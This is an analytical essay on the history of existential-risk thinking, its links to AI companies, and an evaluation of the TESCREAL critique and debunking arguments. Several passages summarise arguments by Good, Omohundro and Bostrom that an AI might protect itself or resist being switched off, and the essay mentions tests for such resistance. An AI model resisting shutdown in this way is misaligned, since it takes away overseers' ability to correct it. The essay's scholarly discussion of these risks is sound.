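The transhumanist wave consisted of a fairly small group of philosophers, scientists and futurists. Some of its important figures had come to the subject by routes other than transhumanism. The philosopher John Leslie published *The End of the World* in 1996, and the astronomer Martin Rees wrote in 2003 that civilisation had perhaps a 50% chance of surviving the century. In 2005 Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, within a new school paid for by the computer entrepreneur James Martin. Researchers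 in this wave usually studied one possible cause at a time, such as an asteroid or an AI, and traced how it might lead to catastrophe.

Effective altruists transformed the field after 2009. They brought in many new people, who did not have to accept transhumanism, and most of the earlier researchers joined them. They chose causes by how important, neglected and tractable each one was. Someone using this approach could work on AI without thinking it was the most likely cause of disaster, because few others were working on it and extra effort might achieve more than in, say, nuclear security.

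In 2012, Huw Price founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge with Rees and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The Future of Life Institute opened in 2014, Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2016, and Greaves's Global Priorities Institute at Oxford in 2018. Beard and Torres credit effective altruists with helping to found such centres, and consider the resources they brought perhaps their most significant contribution to the field.

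The largest funder was Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, whose money came mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It made the grants mentioned earlier to Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and for work on AI risk. *Existential Risk and the Technological Understanding of Being* (Hecker, 2018) names Tallinn, Elon Musk, Bill Gates, Reid Hoffman and Peter Thiel among the field's other supporters from the technology industry. Despite this support, Oxford closed the institute in 2024.

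The pluralist wave differed mainly in who did the research. As the field grew, it attracted researchers from the earth sciences, disaster studies and public policy, several of them at Cambridge. In 2018 a group there that included an ecologist, a geneticist and a specialist in disaster law proposed studying which vital systems might fail, how the damage would spread around the world, and why people might be unable to stop it. A regional famine, for example, threatens humanity only if its effects spread far beyond the region. Many of these researchers wrote about "human extinction" or "civilisation collapse" instead of lost potential, and they paid more attention to nearer-term dangers from AI, such as malicious use.

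Beard and Torres have a stake in the changes they describe. The achievements their chapter credits to the pluralist wave include Torres's own work on people who might deliberately cause a catastrophe. But they acknowledge that the pluralists had not taken over the field. At the time they were describing, longtermist effective altruists made up a large part of it, perhaps a significant majority.

### From institutes to AI companies

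People who worried about superintelligence also helped start some of the companies trying to build it. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman in 2010. That year Hassabis and Legg spoke at the Singularity Summit, a conference organised by Yudkowsky's institute, and met Thiel through the conference. He became one of DeepMind's first investors, and Tallinn invested too. In an interview posted on LessWrong in 2011, Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century".

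In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Ten months later he, Musk and others announced OpenAI. In a 2023 tweet, Altman said that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017. In its grant notice, the foundation disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as its director.

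Amodei left OpenAI with several colleagues and founded Anthropic in 2021. The company announced that Tallinn had led its first major funding round, worth $124 million, and that Moskovitz was among the other investors.

These documents show close personal and financial ties between the companies and the movements that developed the vocabulary. They are weaker evidence of what each founder believed about the distant future. Altman's blog post, for example, was about whether humanity would continue to exist, and someone with no interest in posthumans could have written it.

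### "Existential" without existentialism

As the field grew, it had little contact with an older body of philosophy that also used the word "existential". Schuster and Woods (2021) complain in *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, in their book *Calamity Theory*, that they have found no interview or essay by anyone in the field that discusses what the word means. Researchers use it as though it simply meant that all of human existence is in danger.

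For existentialist philosophers, existence is what each person experiences first-hand, in a particular body and situation, knowing that it will end. Several of them also thought about extinction. Friedrich Nietzsche began an 1873 essay with a fable about clever animals on a distant star who invent knowledge and die when the star cools. He treated mortality as a condition in which people have to find meaning. Schuster and Woods think Bostrom instead treats it as a problem for posthumans to solve. They would rather begin with the dangers people already live with, including racism and economic oppression, and with the ways people look after one another.

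Beard and Torres's claim about the word is slightly too strong. The Cambridge philosopher Adrian Currie, whom they quote, defined an existential risk as a threat to "some thing's existence" and explained that the thing might be a species or a culture. But Currie does not draw on existentialism there either. Hecker similarly found that researchers on existential risk seemed to believe they were almost alone with their concerns, even though Hannah Arendt, Martin Heidegger and Günther Anders had all written about technology and human survival after the war.

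If the field had known these philosophers better, it might have noticed different harms and described a good future differently. It would not have learned how likely an AI is to escape control. Wiener's and Good's arguments on that question do not depend on what "existential" means.

### What each line contributed

The fear of losing control of AI comes from work that predates the transhumanist movement. By 1970 Wiener had explained how we might give a machine the wrong purpose, and Good had explained how a machine might become far more intelligent than we are and prevent us from switching it off. By the time the movement formed, nuclear-age scientists and philosophers had also made human extinction a subject for serious research and argued that the loss would go beyond the deaths themselves.

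Writers in the newer line made some of these arguments more general. Good had described one way a machine might keep itself running. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that many kinds of AI would protect themselves. This was an early statement of instrumental convergence, which Bostrom developed in 2012. Their arguments are about what machines would do, so whether they are right doesn't depend on what future one hopes for.

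The emphasis on humanity's potential also comes from the newer line of thought. Parfit had counted lost achievements among the harms of extinction, but Bostrom went further and classed a permanent failure to become posthuman as an existential catastrophe, even if humanity survived. The astronomical scale of the stakes is new too. Bostrom's estimate of 10³⁸ simulated lives for a single century is about 2 × 10²³ times Sagan's total for 10 million years.

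## What does the TESCREAL critique claim, and does its history hold up?

Transhumanists coined the term "existential risk," and Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres trace transhumanism back to eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children. They make this case in an April 2024 paper in the online journal First Monday. The paper is mainly about the attempt to build AGI. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page presenting the paper, Gebru's research institute DAIR asks how AGI became a dominant goal in AI and what drives people to pursue it.

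The acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism, in its modern form, comes from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. His *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010) looks forward to a time when humans have merged with their technology, spread to the stars and learned to engineer space and time. The argument of the paper comes down to six claims:

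1. The seven ideologies form a single bundle.
2. They descend from Anglo-American eugenics, by way of transhumanism.
3. The eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes persist among their adherents.
4. The ideologies motivate the race to build AGI.
5. Talk of safety and existential risk helps the builders avoid accountability for harm they are already doing.
6. Researchers should build well-defined systems for particular tasks instead.

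Readers can accept some of the six and reject others. For example, an engineer who has never heard of eugenics might agree that only a system with a definite purpose can be properly tested.

### One bundle or several movements?

The acronym began as shorthand. In a discussion published as Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres recalled that early drafts had become unmanageable because so many of the people in them belonged to several movements. Bostrom, for example, was a transhumanist who had taken part in the Extropian movement, had close ties to rationalists and effective altruists, and helped found longtermism, so it was easier to call him a "TESCREAList".

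Gebru and Torres also have more substantial reasons for treating the movements as a unit. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025), a summary with the same title as the paper, lists four. The movements have common roots and members. They share an eschatology (a doctrine about humanity's ultimate fate) in which AI brings either paradise or doom. They share discriminatory attitudes and a preoccupation with intelligence. And they are very influential, especially in the technology industry, whose billionaires have funded much of their work.

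These reasons mix three kinds of connection, and evidence of one is not evidence of the others. Two movements may share members, as a church and a chess club might. One may borrow ideas from another without adopting its aims, as Karl Marx took much of his theory of value from David Ricardo, a stockbroker who favoured free trade. Or they may have the same aims without knowing of each other.

Shared membership is easy to document. Bostrom's institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism for years, and Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Summit with Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, an online digest of the paper, adds that Anthropic raised $704 million within a year of its founding, $500 million of it from the companies of Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist later convicted of fraud. But connections like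 these can be overstated. Globaia lists a $5.16 million grant from Open Philanthropy under Elon Musk's company xAI, although the money went to the Center for AI Safety, whose director advises xAI.

Some of the borrowing is equally clear. Goertzel popularised the term "AGI", which he got from his former employee Shane Legg, of DeepMind. But Torres's claim in *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?* that effective altruism emerged out of Rationalism is weak. New Humanist's *A dangerous calculation* gives a different origin. Toby Ord pledged £1 million of his future earnings to charity, and William MacAskill, then a student, offered to help him find the best ways to give. They started their organisation in Oxford in 2009, the same year that Yudkowsky launched LessWrong, and their followers promoted charities that distribute mosquito nets. Neither community grew out of the other, though they later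 influenced each other a great deal.

It is harder to establish that the movements share values. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk, grants that the label captures something they have in common. Yudkowsky wants an indefinite pause in AI research because he expects AGI to wipe out humanity, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay will cause deaths. Yet both assume that human minds are not special, that AI will do much to determine the future, and that intelligences descended from us should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose shared belief in elections would be obvious to a medieval peasant.

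Brennan objects that Torres confuses the premises of a conversation with the beliefs of everyone taking part in it. An effective altruist may fear advanced AI but reject transhumanism. Many people who work on AI have never heard of any of the seven ideologies, as Gebru and Torres acknowledge.

Gebru and Torres do not fully agree on what values the movements share. In the Truthdig discussion, Gebru said that Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism need not be transhumanist, and suggested that what the movements shared was the aim of maximising some sort of utility. Torres agreed that utilitarianism had been hugely influential, but said that a person could belong to any of several of these movements without being a utilitarian. In the later reply to doubters, Torres says that nobody counts as a TESCREAList without a "posthuman eschatology", the belief that we ought to create one or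 more posthuman species, and adds that Gebru may see this differently.

This condition makes the label much more precise but the movement smaller. It excludes anyone who gives only to malaria charities and anyone who fears AI simply because it might kill their children. Torres does not always seem to apply it. In *The Media Is Failing Us*, Torres (2026) names Jacob Coxon among the people "in the TESCREAL movement" to whom journalists have given a platform. Coxon's background in London's rationalist circles is evidence of shared membership, but none of the posts Axios quoted expresses a wish for posthumans.

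Torres also defends TESCREAL as a term of intellectual history. Torres imagines a party in Silicon Valley where guests quarrel over whether posthumans should be digital or biological, whether machines may replace us, and whether to solve alignment before building superintelligence, but all look forward to posthumans colonising the universe. Torres argues that nobody can fully explain the race to build superintelligence without mentioning all seven ideologies, and challenges critics such as the philosopher Seth Lazar to try. Even if that is true, it does not make the seven a single worldview. A full explanation of the First World War has to include both Serbian nationalism and Prussian militarism, though they were separate movements.

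Nobody knows how many real partygoers share the views of the imaginary ones. Torres writes that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley is a transhumanist. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?* guessed that 5% to 10% of adults in Silicon Valley are, and fewer than 20% of those who work for technology companies. Neither cited a survey. The writer RU Sirius, who has long been associated with transhumanism, also pressed Torres in an interview on whether many people accept the whole TESCREAL bundle.

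In 2023, James Hughes and Eli Sennesh objected from the political left that the acronym erased progressive transhumanism. Torres and Gebru were already using it in public but had not yet published the paper. Hughes, a sociologist who once ran the World Transhumanist Association, had argued in *Citizen Cyborg* (2004) that democratic governments should regulate enhancement technologies and make them available to everyone. Torres now describes the core of the bundle as a *libertarian* version of transhumanism. Torres thereby concedes much of the objection, because Hughes's version falls outside that core, but the "T" in the acronym still stands for transhumanism as a whole.

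Vilaça accuses Torres of the fallacy of composition, which is assuming that whatever is true of a group's members is true of the group. He is replying to Torres's 2025 article on extinction, which suggests in a footnote that one might classify versions of the TESCREAL ideologies as "pro-extinctionist". He also complains that the article uses two of Bostrom's texts to represent transhumanists, and that two are too few to represent even Bostrom. That complaint applies less to the 2024 paper, which, according to Jaiswal, uses writings by leading figures in the AGI movement, investigative journalism and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. The acronym also makes it easy to commit the opposite fallacy, the fallacy of division, by assuming that what is true of the bundle is true of each person in it.

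### From Galton to the Extropians

The English scientist Francis Galton argued in *Hereditary Genius* (1869) that people inherit their abilities, and that careful marriages over several generations could produce a highly gifted race. He coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. "Positive" eugenics encouraged supposedly superior people to have more children, while "negative" eugenics prevented others from having any. California began sterilising people by force in 1909 and continued until 1979. Nazi Germany used California's programme as a model.

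The biologist Julian Huxley links eugenics to the word "transhumanism". In 1957 he proposed the word for the belief that the human species can "transcend itself", and two years later he became president of the British Eugenics Society. The historian Riskin (2026) quotes his comparison of humanity to someone suddenly appointed managing director of "the business of evolution" in *Eugenics and the Modern Synthesis, Part II*, an essay for the Los Angeles Review of Books. Riskin remarks that another word for taking that job was "eugenics". This part of the lineage is well documented, and transhumanists do not hide it. Bostrom included Huxley in his own history of the movement.

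The link from Huxley to the Extropians is less certain, because three decades separate his essay from their movement. They shared his hope that humanity would transcend itself, but they could also draw on Good's idea of an intelligence explosion and Moravec's ideas about robots. Their enthusiasm for free markets owed nothing to eugenics, which governments had enforced. Torres's claim that eugenicists "developed" transhumanism is true of Huxley's version, but the Extropians' version had several sources.

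Other writers have proposed different origins. The physicist J. D. Bernal, a Marxist, imagined human brains living on in machines and colonies in space as early as 1929, which supports Hughes and Sennesh's view that the tradition has a left-wing branch. *What AI debates have to do with alchemy* compares today's hopes of eternal life and limitless wealth to those of the Renaissance alchemists, who also won the support of rulers. Torres suggests that a deeper history would include capitalism and the ideas of Francis Bacon. *Exploring the Anti-TESCREAL Ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the same method to the critics, tracing their talk of millenarianism, the expectation of a coming paradise on earth, to theological debates of the early and mid-twentieth century.

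Because the idea of existential risk has so many possible sources, the critics need to show that eugenics contributed something the others did not. The most likely candidate is a concern with inherited intelligence, and there is some evidence for it in the 2002 paper that introduced existential risk. In that paper, Bostrom listed "dysgenic" pressures among his "crunches", using a term from the eugenics movement for selection that makes a population worse. He reasoned that an advanced society might depend on having enough intellectually talented people, and that in some places such people seemed to be having fewer children. But he largely dismissed the danger, because IQ scores had been rising for decades and evolution was so slow that other developments would make the issue irrelevant first.

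This passage shows that the original catalogue of existential risks included a eugenic worry, though only as a minor item. The same paper's argument about badly programmed superintelligence doesn't rely on that worry. It resembles the arguments Wiener and Good made, neither of which required a theory of heredity.

The case for a eugenic lineage is weakest for effective altruism, which began with a focus on global poverty. Torres includes the movement mainly because longtermism developed within it. That justifies mentioning effective altruism in a history of longtermism, but it doesn't show that the movement descends from eugenics.

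### Does "eugenics" keep its meaning?

Gebru and Torres distinguish two waves of eugenics. Eugenicists in the first wave tried to control reproduction across whole populations, an approach that needed many generations to work. The second wave followed advances in genetic engineering and biotechnology, which made it possible in theory to "improve" people within a single generation. In the Truthdig discussion, Torres said the two waves differ mainly in method, and described transhumanism as a "liberal eugenics" that people contrast with the old authoritarian kind.

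The philosopher Nicholas Agar used the phrase "liberal eugenics" in the 1990s to defend parents' freedom to choose some of their children's genetic traits, so the phrase is not merely an insult. Agar later wrote a book opposing radical enhancement, which shows that a person can defend something called eugenics without supporting the transhumanist future. Hughes does support that future, but he rejects the eugenicists' politics.

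Whether the word "eugenics" keeps its meaning when applied to the two later projects depends on which features of eugenics one considers essential. The table compares those projects with the coercive programmes of the first wave.

| | First-wave programmes | Transhumanist enhancement | Building AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Who has children | The bodies and minds of people or their children | A machine is added; human heredity stays the same |
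| Who decides | Governments and doctors, often by force | Individuals and parents, at least in theory | Companies and their investors |
| Does it rank people? | Yes, often by race, class or disability | It ranks traits, and some advocates also rank people | Not in itself |

The ambition to take charge of human evolution connects the first two columns. Kevles (2016) also connects them in *The History of Eugenics*, writing that gene editing might realise an old eugenic dream. But he expects the pressure to come from commercial and consumer interests, not from a state that decides who is fit. Torres doubts that the liberal version would stay liberal. That fear is reasonable, because if most parents selected for intelligence, the rest might feel they had no choice. But it is a prediction about what enhancement would lead to, whereas forced sterilisation was the first wave's official policy.

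The third column has much less in common with the first, because training a model doesn't change anyone's heredity. To call this eugenics, Gebru and Torres have to treat the wish to create a superior being as the essential feature, and they do describe AGI as a quest for something like a machine-god. That description suits Goertzel, who wrote openly of "transhuman AGI". But if the term "eugenics" also covered an engineer who wants a program that can do most office work, it would no longer involve heredity or selection.

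Vilaça objects that calling a view eugenic makes it sound reprehensible, so the critic no longer has to explain what is wrong with it. He has a personal interest because the phrase "digital eugenics" has been used against him, but he makes a good case that it does not fit his work. In another article, Torres writes that digital eugenicists "want to do away with biology altogether", which Vilaça never proposed. The word "eugenics" horrifies people because of the sterilisations and murders. If a writer applies it to projects that involve neither, readers may feel the same horror without noticing that the meaning has changed.

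### The email and the uses of IQ

Gebru and Torres argue that the old prejudices survive in the TESCREAL bundle. Their best-known evidence is an email that Bostrom sent to the Extropian mailing list in 1996, when he was in his early twenties. In it, he endorsed the statement that Black people are less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur while discussing how outsiders would hear such remarks. Truthdig's *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics* quotes the end of the message, where Bostrom wrote that he and many others on the list would appreciate such "unabashed objectivity", but that it might be less effective for communicating with people "out there".

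Bostrom published an apology in January 2023, after learning that someone might be about to circulate the email. He called it disgusting, said it did not represent his views then or now, and noted that he had apologised within a day of writing it. He said he was not an expert on whether genes contribute to differences in ability between groups and would leave the question to others. Critics saw this as a refusal to retract the original claim. Bostrom also denied supporting eugenics in the usual sense, but pointed out that bioethicists sometimes use the term to include genetic screening during fertility treatment. The Centre for Effective Altruism publicly condemned the email.

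Globaia reports other messages from the same year in which leading Extropians ranked races by intelligence, and in which members worried that journalists would call them neo-Nazis. Torres adds that several prominent longtermists have cited Charles Murray's work with approval. Murray co-wrote *The Bell Curve* (1994), which suggested that genes might partly explain differences in average IQ between races. Torres also mentions Peter Singer, a philosopher who inspired many effective altruists and co-wrote a book in the 1980s defending infanticide for some severely disabled babies.

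In a more recent example, Carla Cremer, who co-wrote *Democratising Risk*, described an internal scoring system in the effective altruism movement that gave points only for an IQ above 120 and deducted them from a candidate with an average score of 100. This shows that someone was willing to measure a person's usefulness partly by IQ, but not that they believed in a racial hierarchy. Alfred Binet designed the first widely used intelligence test to find French schoolchildren who needed extra help, and American eugenicists adopted it afterwards.

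The evidence shows that some influential people, including Bostrom, expressed racist or demeaning views. It does not show that such views are "pervasive", as Gebru and Torres contend. That would require a survey of members, ideally with a comparison to other academics or technology workers. Torres belonged to the movement for ten years and was surprised by how many examples there were once one started looking. This insider testimony is relevant evidence, but anyone who searches a large community's archives for offensive remarks will probably find some.

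### Why are companies building AGI?

In the 2023 Truthdig article *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres called the TESCREAL ideologies "a central reason" why OpenAI and DeepMind were trying to create AGI. The friendships and investments behind those companies make this plausible. By November 2026, Torres was making the stronger claim that every major company in the race had emerged directly from the TESCREAL movement, that the founders originally wanted to create a posthuman utopia, and that profit became significant only after ChatGPT's release in 2022.

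The stronger claim explains why some people founded laboratories with little prospect of revenue, but it explains less well why large corporations joined them. Google was already a giant advertising business when it bought DeepMind in 2014, and Microsoft's investment in OpenAI grew to a reported $10 billion in 2023. Meta and China's Alibaba, which also declared AGI a goal, began as a social network and an online marketplace.

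Transhumanists also did not invent the goal of building human-level AI. The 1955 proposal that launched AI as a field already aimed at machines capable of the most advanced human thought. Researchers then failed to keep their grand promises, funding collapsed, and many of them stopped talking about human-level machines. Goertzel, Legg and their contemporaries revived the goal in the 2000s and called it "artificial general intelligence". The history supports Gebru and Torres if they mean that the movements revived the goal and helped finance it, but not if they mean that nobody would otherwise have pursued it.

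Belief and profit are also hard to separate. Maréchal observes that when SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026, much of its pitch to investors depended on the claim that the industry was about to create AGI or superintelligence. An executive who says this may believe it, want the shares to sell, or both. Investors can find the claim persuasive without caring about mind uploading.

### Safety talk and untestable machines

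Gebru and Torres argue that by presenting AGI as a safety problem, a company can call itself a guardian of humanity's future while it sells unsafe products and gathers power. They cite harms that have already occurred. Kenyan workers earned as little as $1.32 an hour labelling descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI's filters. The organisers of LAION-5B, a collection of about 5 billion images used to train image generators, withdrew it in December 2023 after researchers found child sexual abuse material in it.

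These harms are real whatever anyone thinks about extinction. The claim that talk of extinction helped the companies escape responsibility needs examples of a regulator, court or journalist who excused them because of it. The paper's most suggestive quotation comes from Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, who was asked about present harms such as biometric surveillance and replied that once we are all extinct, the other issues "cease to even matter". His answer puts present harms aside, but he campaigns against the AI race and does not run an AI company. Musk is a better example of the conduct the critics have in mind, since he signed the institute's call for a pause in 2023 and founded xAI three months later.

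The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* suggests another way companies may have avoided scrutiny. It argues that the Biden and Trump administrations both helped American companies try to win the race to AGI by investing, using executive power and failing to regulate. If so, officials held back from regulating because they wanted the United States to get the technology first, which is almost the opposite of being distracted by fear that it would kill them.

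The argument for well-defined systems does not depend on the paper's historical claims. According to the abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, engineers can evaluate a system built for a specific purpose but cannot properly test an undefined one for safety. If a hospital buys a program to detect broken wrists, engineers can run it on thousands of X-rays, count the fractures it misses and state which patients it suits. A system that is supposed to do anything for anyone has no defined set of uses, so nobody can know which tests would be enough. In 2022 Meta offered its model Galactica as a tool that could summarise papers, solve mathematical problems and more. It withdrew the public demonstration after three days because users had obtained nonsense that sounded authoritative.

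*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by considering what makes a research goal scientifically sound and who should choose it, so readers can accept the recommendation without accepting the claim of a eugenic lineage. Still, a general system can be partly tested. Evaluators can check whether a model helps people make weapons or resists being switched off, even if they can never cover every situation in which someone might use it.

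### What follows for warnings against building AGI?

Gebru and Torres treat promises of utopia and warnings of apocalypse as parts of the same outlook, since both assume an immensely powerful machine, and many of the people who issue the warnings still think the benefits are worth the risk. This is a fair criticism of a chief executive who says that AI might kill everyone and keeps building it, but not of someone who gives the same warning and wants the work to stop, such as Bill McKibben, who never wanted the utopia. Torres answers that Yudkowsky wants to stop only until researchers have solved alignment, and then to build superintelligence as soon as possible, but that is a disagreement about what to do after the danger has passed.

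Torres suspects that TESCREALists coordinated the publicity for Coxon's resignation. If they did, that would help explain why so many people heard about the resignation, but it would not show whether Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% was too high.

Parts of the critique make the danger look greater. If nobody can properly test AGI for safety, that is a reason to worry about the companies trying to build it. If some of the builders would be content for machines to replace humanity, they may take less care to prevent it. Torres warns that a superintelligence "aligned" with the TESCREAL worldview would probably cause human extinction. According to Brennan, Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one.

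## When does the origin of a belief count against it?

Even if Gebru and Torres's history were right in every detail, and an unbroken line ran from Galton through the Extropians to the researchers who now warn about AI, it would not follow that AI is safe. Concluding that a claim is false merely because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. LibreTexts' *Genetic Fallacy*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of someone who insists that a senator's reasons must be bad because she got the idea from a dream. The idea may still be good, and we can find out by examining her reasons.

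Nazi Germany was the first country to pass a public smoking ban, according to the Blog of the APA's *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (2021). German scientists were among the first to establish that smoking causes cancer, and Hitler, who hated smoking, gave his own money to an institute that studied the dangers of tobacco. When Western countries considered bans much later, the tobacco industry was quick to point out the Nazi precedent. The history was accurate, but it had no bearing on whether smoke damages the lungs.

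The philosophers Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel named the genetic fallacy in 1934. Four years later, Hans Reichenbach distinguished how someone arrived at a theory from whether it is justified. In *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking* (2019), Srinivasan thinks Reichenbach had a personal motive. The Nazis condemned theories of "Jewish origin", including his, and he wrote his book in Istanbul after losing his post in Berlin. She adds that if Reichenbach was right, this history is irrelevant to whether his distinction is justified.

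But the origin of a belief does sometimes matter. For decades, cigarette companies told the public that nobody had proved smoking dangerous. Discounting this assurance because of its source was not a fallacy, since the companies would have said the same thing whether or not cigarettes killed people. They were asking the public to take their word as evidence, and how much someone's word counts as evidence depends on why they give it.

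Klement's *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* describes a form of argument that can be challenged by asking where a belief came from. People sometimes infer that a belief is probably true because its truth would best explain why anyone holds it. If three strangers tell a driver that the bridge ahead is closed, the likeliest explanation is that it is closed. The driver should reconsider after learning that all three had read the same hoax message. Much of the public argument about AI has this form. The insiders Axios quoted gave few reasons, and their posts alarmed readers mainly because people who had seen unreleased models were frightened. If that fear is treated as evidence, it is fair for a critic to ask what caused it.

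### How a debunking argument works

A reader might believe every word of a book about events on a distant planet, then learn that it is a novel whose author knew nothing about any distant planet. *Debunking arguments* (Korman 2019) uses this example to illustrate two premises that debunking arguments share, whether they target beliefs about morality, mathematics, religion or the colours of objects. The first is that the facts in question have nothing to do with why we hold the belief. The second is that once we realise this, we are no longer justified in holding it. If a process would have produced a belief whether or not it was true, the process gives us no reason to hold it.

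Debunking arguments are ancient. The Greek philosopher Xenophanes observed that people imagine gods with human bodies, and that horses, if they could draw, would draw gods that looked like horses. But as Srinivasan points out, the gods might look human all the same. The novel's account of the distant planet might also be true by coincidence. A debunking argument takes away a reason for believing something without giving a reason to believe the opposite.

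Forecasts need slightly different treatment, because a future event cannot cause a present belief. Falling air pressure explains both today's forecast of rain and tomorrow's rain, so it is no coincidence when the forecast comes true. Korman discusses replies to debunking arguments that rely on a "third factor" of this kind. A person who expects AI to kill everyone needs one too. It would have to be something already true of AI that could both lead to the catastrophe and explain the belief, such as how fast AI is improving or how it behaves when people try to switch it off. The debunker has to argue that the belief has a different source.

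*The Epistemology of Debunking Argumentation* (2022) concludes that debunking arguments generally have a simple and valid form, and that whether they succeed depends on the particular causal story the debunker tells. A critic who wants to debunk AI warnings therefore needs mostly historical and psychological evidence about how people came to believe them, and naming the form of argument is not enough.

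### A warning in numbers

Ballantyne (2015) begins *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* by noting that most of what we believe comes from the word of others. Few people can examine an unreleased AI model, so the rest have to decide how much to trust someone else's warning about it.

Suppose a listener gives a claim about AI risk a 5% chance of being true, and then a group of researchers warns that it is true. How much the listener should change that estimate depends on how much more likely the group was to give the warning if the claim is true than if it is false. For 1,000 such claims, 50 of them true and 950 false, the table compares a group that is four times as likely to warn about a true claim as about a false one with a group that warns about nearly everything.

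| | Warnings about the 50 true claims | Warnings about the 950 false claims | Share of warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns about 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones (ratio 4) | 40 | 190 | 40 in 230, or about 17% |
| Warns about 88% of true claims and 80% of false ones (ratio 1.1) | 44 | 760 | 44 in 804, or about 5.5% |

The same calculation is quicker with odds:

odds after the warning = odds before × ratio

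A 5% chance means odds of 1 to 19. A ratio of 4 raises those odds to 4 to 19, or about 17%, while a ratio of 1.1 raises them only to 1.1 to 19, or about 5.5%.

A ratio as low as 1.1 might be right if people seldom joined the group unless they already feared AI, if those who stopped worrying left, and if the members shared an ideology that led them to expect catastrophe from any sufficiently powerful machine. A critic who established all this would remove nearly all the support the warning gave, but the listener would return to roughly 5%, not to zero. To push the figure lower, the critic would have to show that the group is *less* likely to issue a warning when the danger is real, and an ideology that makes people expect disaster would not have that effect. It is therefore a mistake to conclude that the danger must be imaginary because the warning comes from transhumanists.

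Other evidence also keeps its value. Suppose people outside the group ran experiments whose results were three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Those results alone would raise the claim's probability from 5% to about 14%. They would raise it to just under 15% when combined with the debunked warning, and to about 39% when combined with a fully credible one. Debunking the warning would therefore make a large difference, but the claim would still be nearly three times as probable as at the start.

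These figures are illustrative, and in practice a critique will seldom be as damaging as the one in the table. If a critique showed that the group was somewhat biased and lowered the ratio from 4 to 2, the listener should settle on about 9.5%. The listener's 5% starting point also has to come from somewhere other than the group's testimony. The median AI researcher in Grace's survey also gave 5%, but a listener who borrowed that figure would already be relying on testimony, and a critic could ask where the researchers got it.

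It also matters whether the group publishes its reasoning. If its members explain step by step why an AI with badly chosen goals might resist being switched off, a reader can assess each step without trusting them. But few readers can check everything. They may still rely on the group's judgement about which premises are plausible and which objections deserve an answer, and to that extent the group's history remains relevant.

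### Irrelevant influences

In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for his graduate work, more or less on a whim. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, roughly that between sentences that are true by definition and sentences that are true because of how the world is. Those from Harvard tended to reject it, though both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen was disturbed that he seemed to hold a philosophical view because of where he had studied.

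*Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova 2016) uses Cohen's case to ask when such a discovery should change someone's mind. Vavova defines an irrelevant influence as anything that has influenced a person's belief but has no bearing on whether it is true. Everyone's beliefs have such influences, so they can't all be grounds for doubt, or hardly anyone would be justified in believing anything about religion or politics. But some clearly are, as when a hypnotist has made you believe that Portland is the capital of Maine.

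Her main thought experiment separates the two. You watch a short video in a laboratory, read data about whether pets help chronically ill old people, and find the data so convincing that you buy your grandmother a puppy. The experimenters then write that the video contained subliminal cues for half of the participants, all of whom came to believe what the cues suggested. They won't tell you which half you were in. It would be unreasonable to conclude that you weren't primed because pet therapy obviously works. Anyone could have been primed at some point, including the experimenter, but she has no particular reason to think she was, while you have learned that there is about a 50% chance you were.

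Vavova concludes from such cases that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good *independent* reason to think they are mistaken. They must set aside the belief and the arguments for it while they assess their own reliability. She rejects the stricter rule that people must give up any belief unless they can independently show that they are reliable. Nobody could meet that standard, because nobody can prove that they are not a brain in a vat.

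She thinks the principle probably requires Cohen to lose confidence. He considered the two universities equally good at training philosophers, so if one of them had led its students astray, it was as likely to be his own. If he knew that Harvard's leading philosopher was a charismatic guru and Oxford's was dull, he would have a reason to suspect that Harvard's students, rather than Oxford's, had been led astray.

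Suppose a researcher first learned to fear AI from friends in the rationalist community. The discovery that some early members of a related movement held racist views would not by itself show that she is likely to be wrong about AI. But if she found that her friends ostracise anyone who questions the danger, she would have the kind of evidence Vavova means. She could not dismiss it by saying she was lucky to meet people who had seen the truth. She could point to the group's good record on other forecasts, if it has one, because that record does not depend on whether AI is dangerous.

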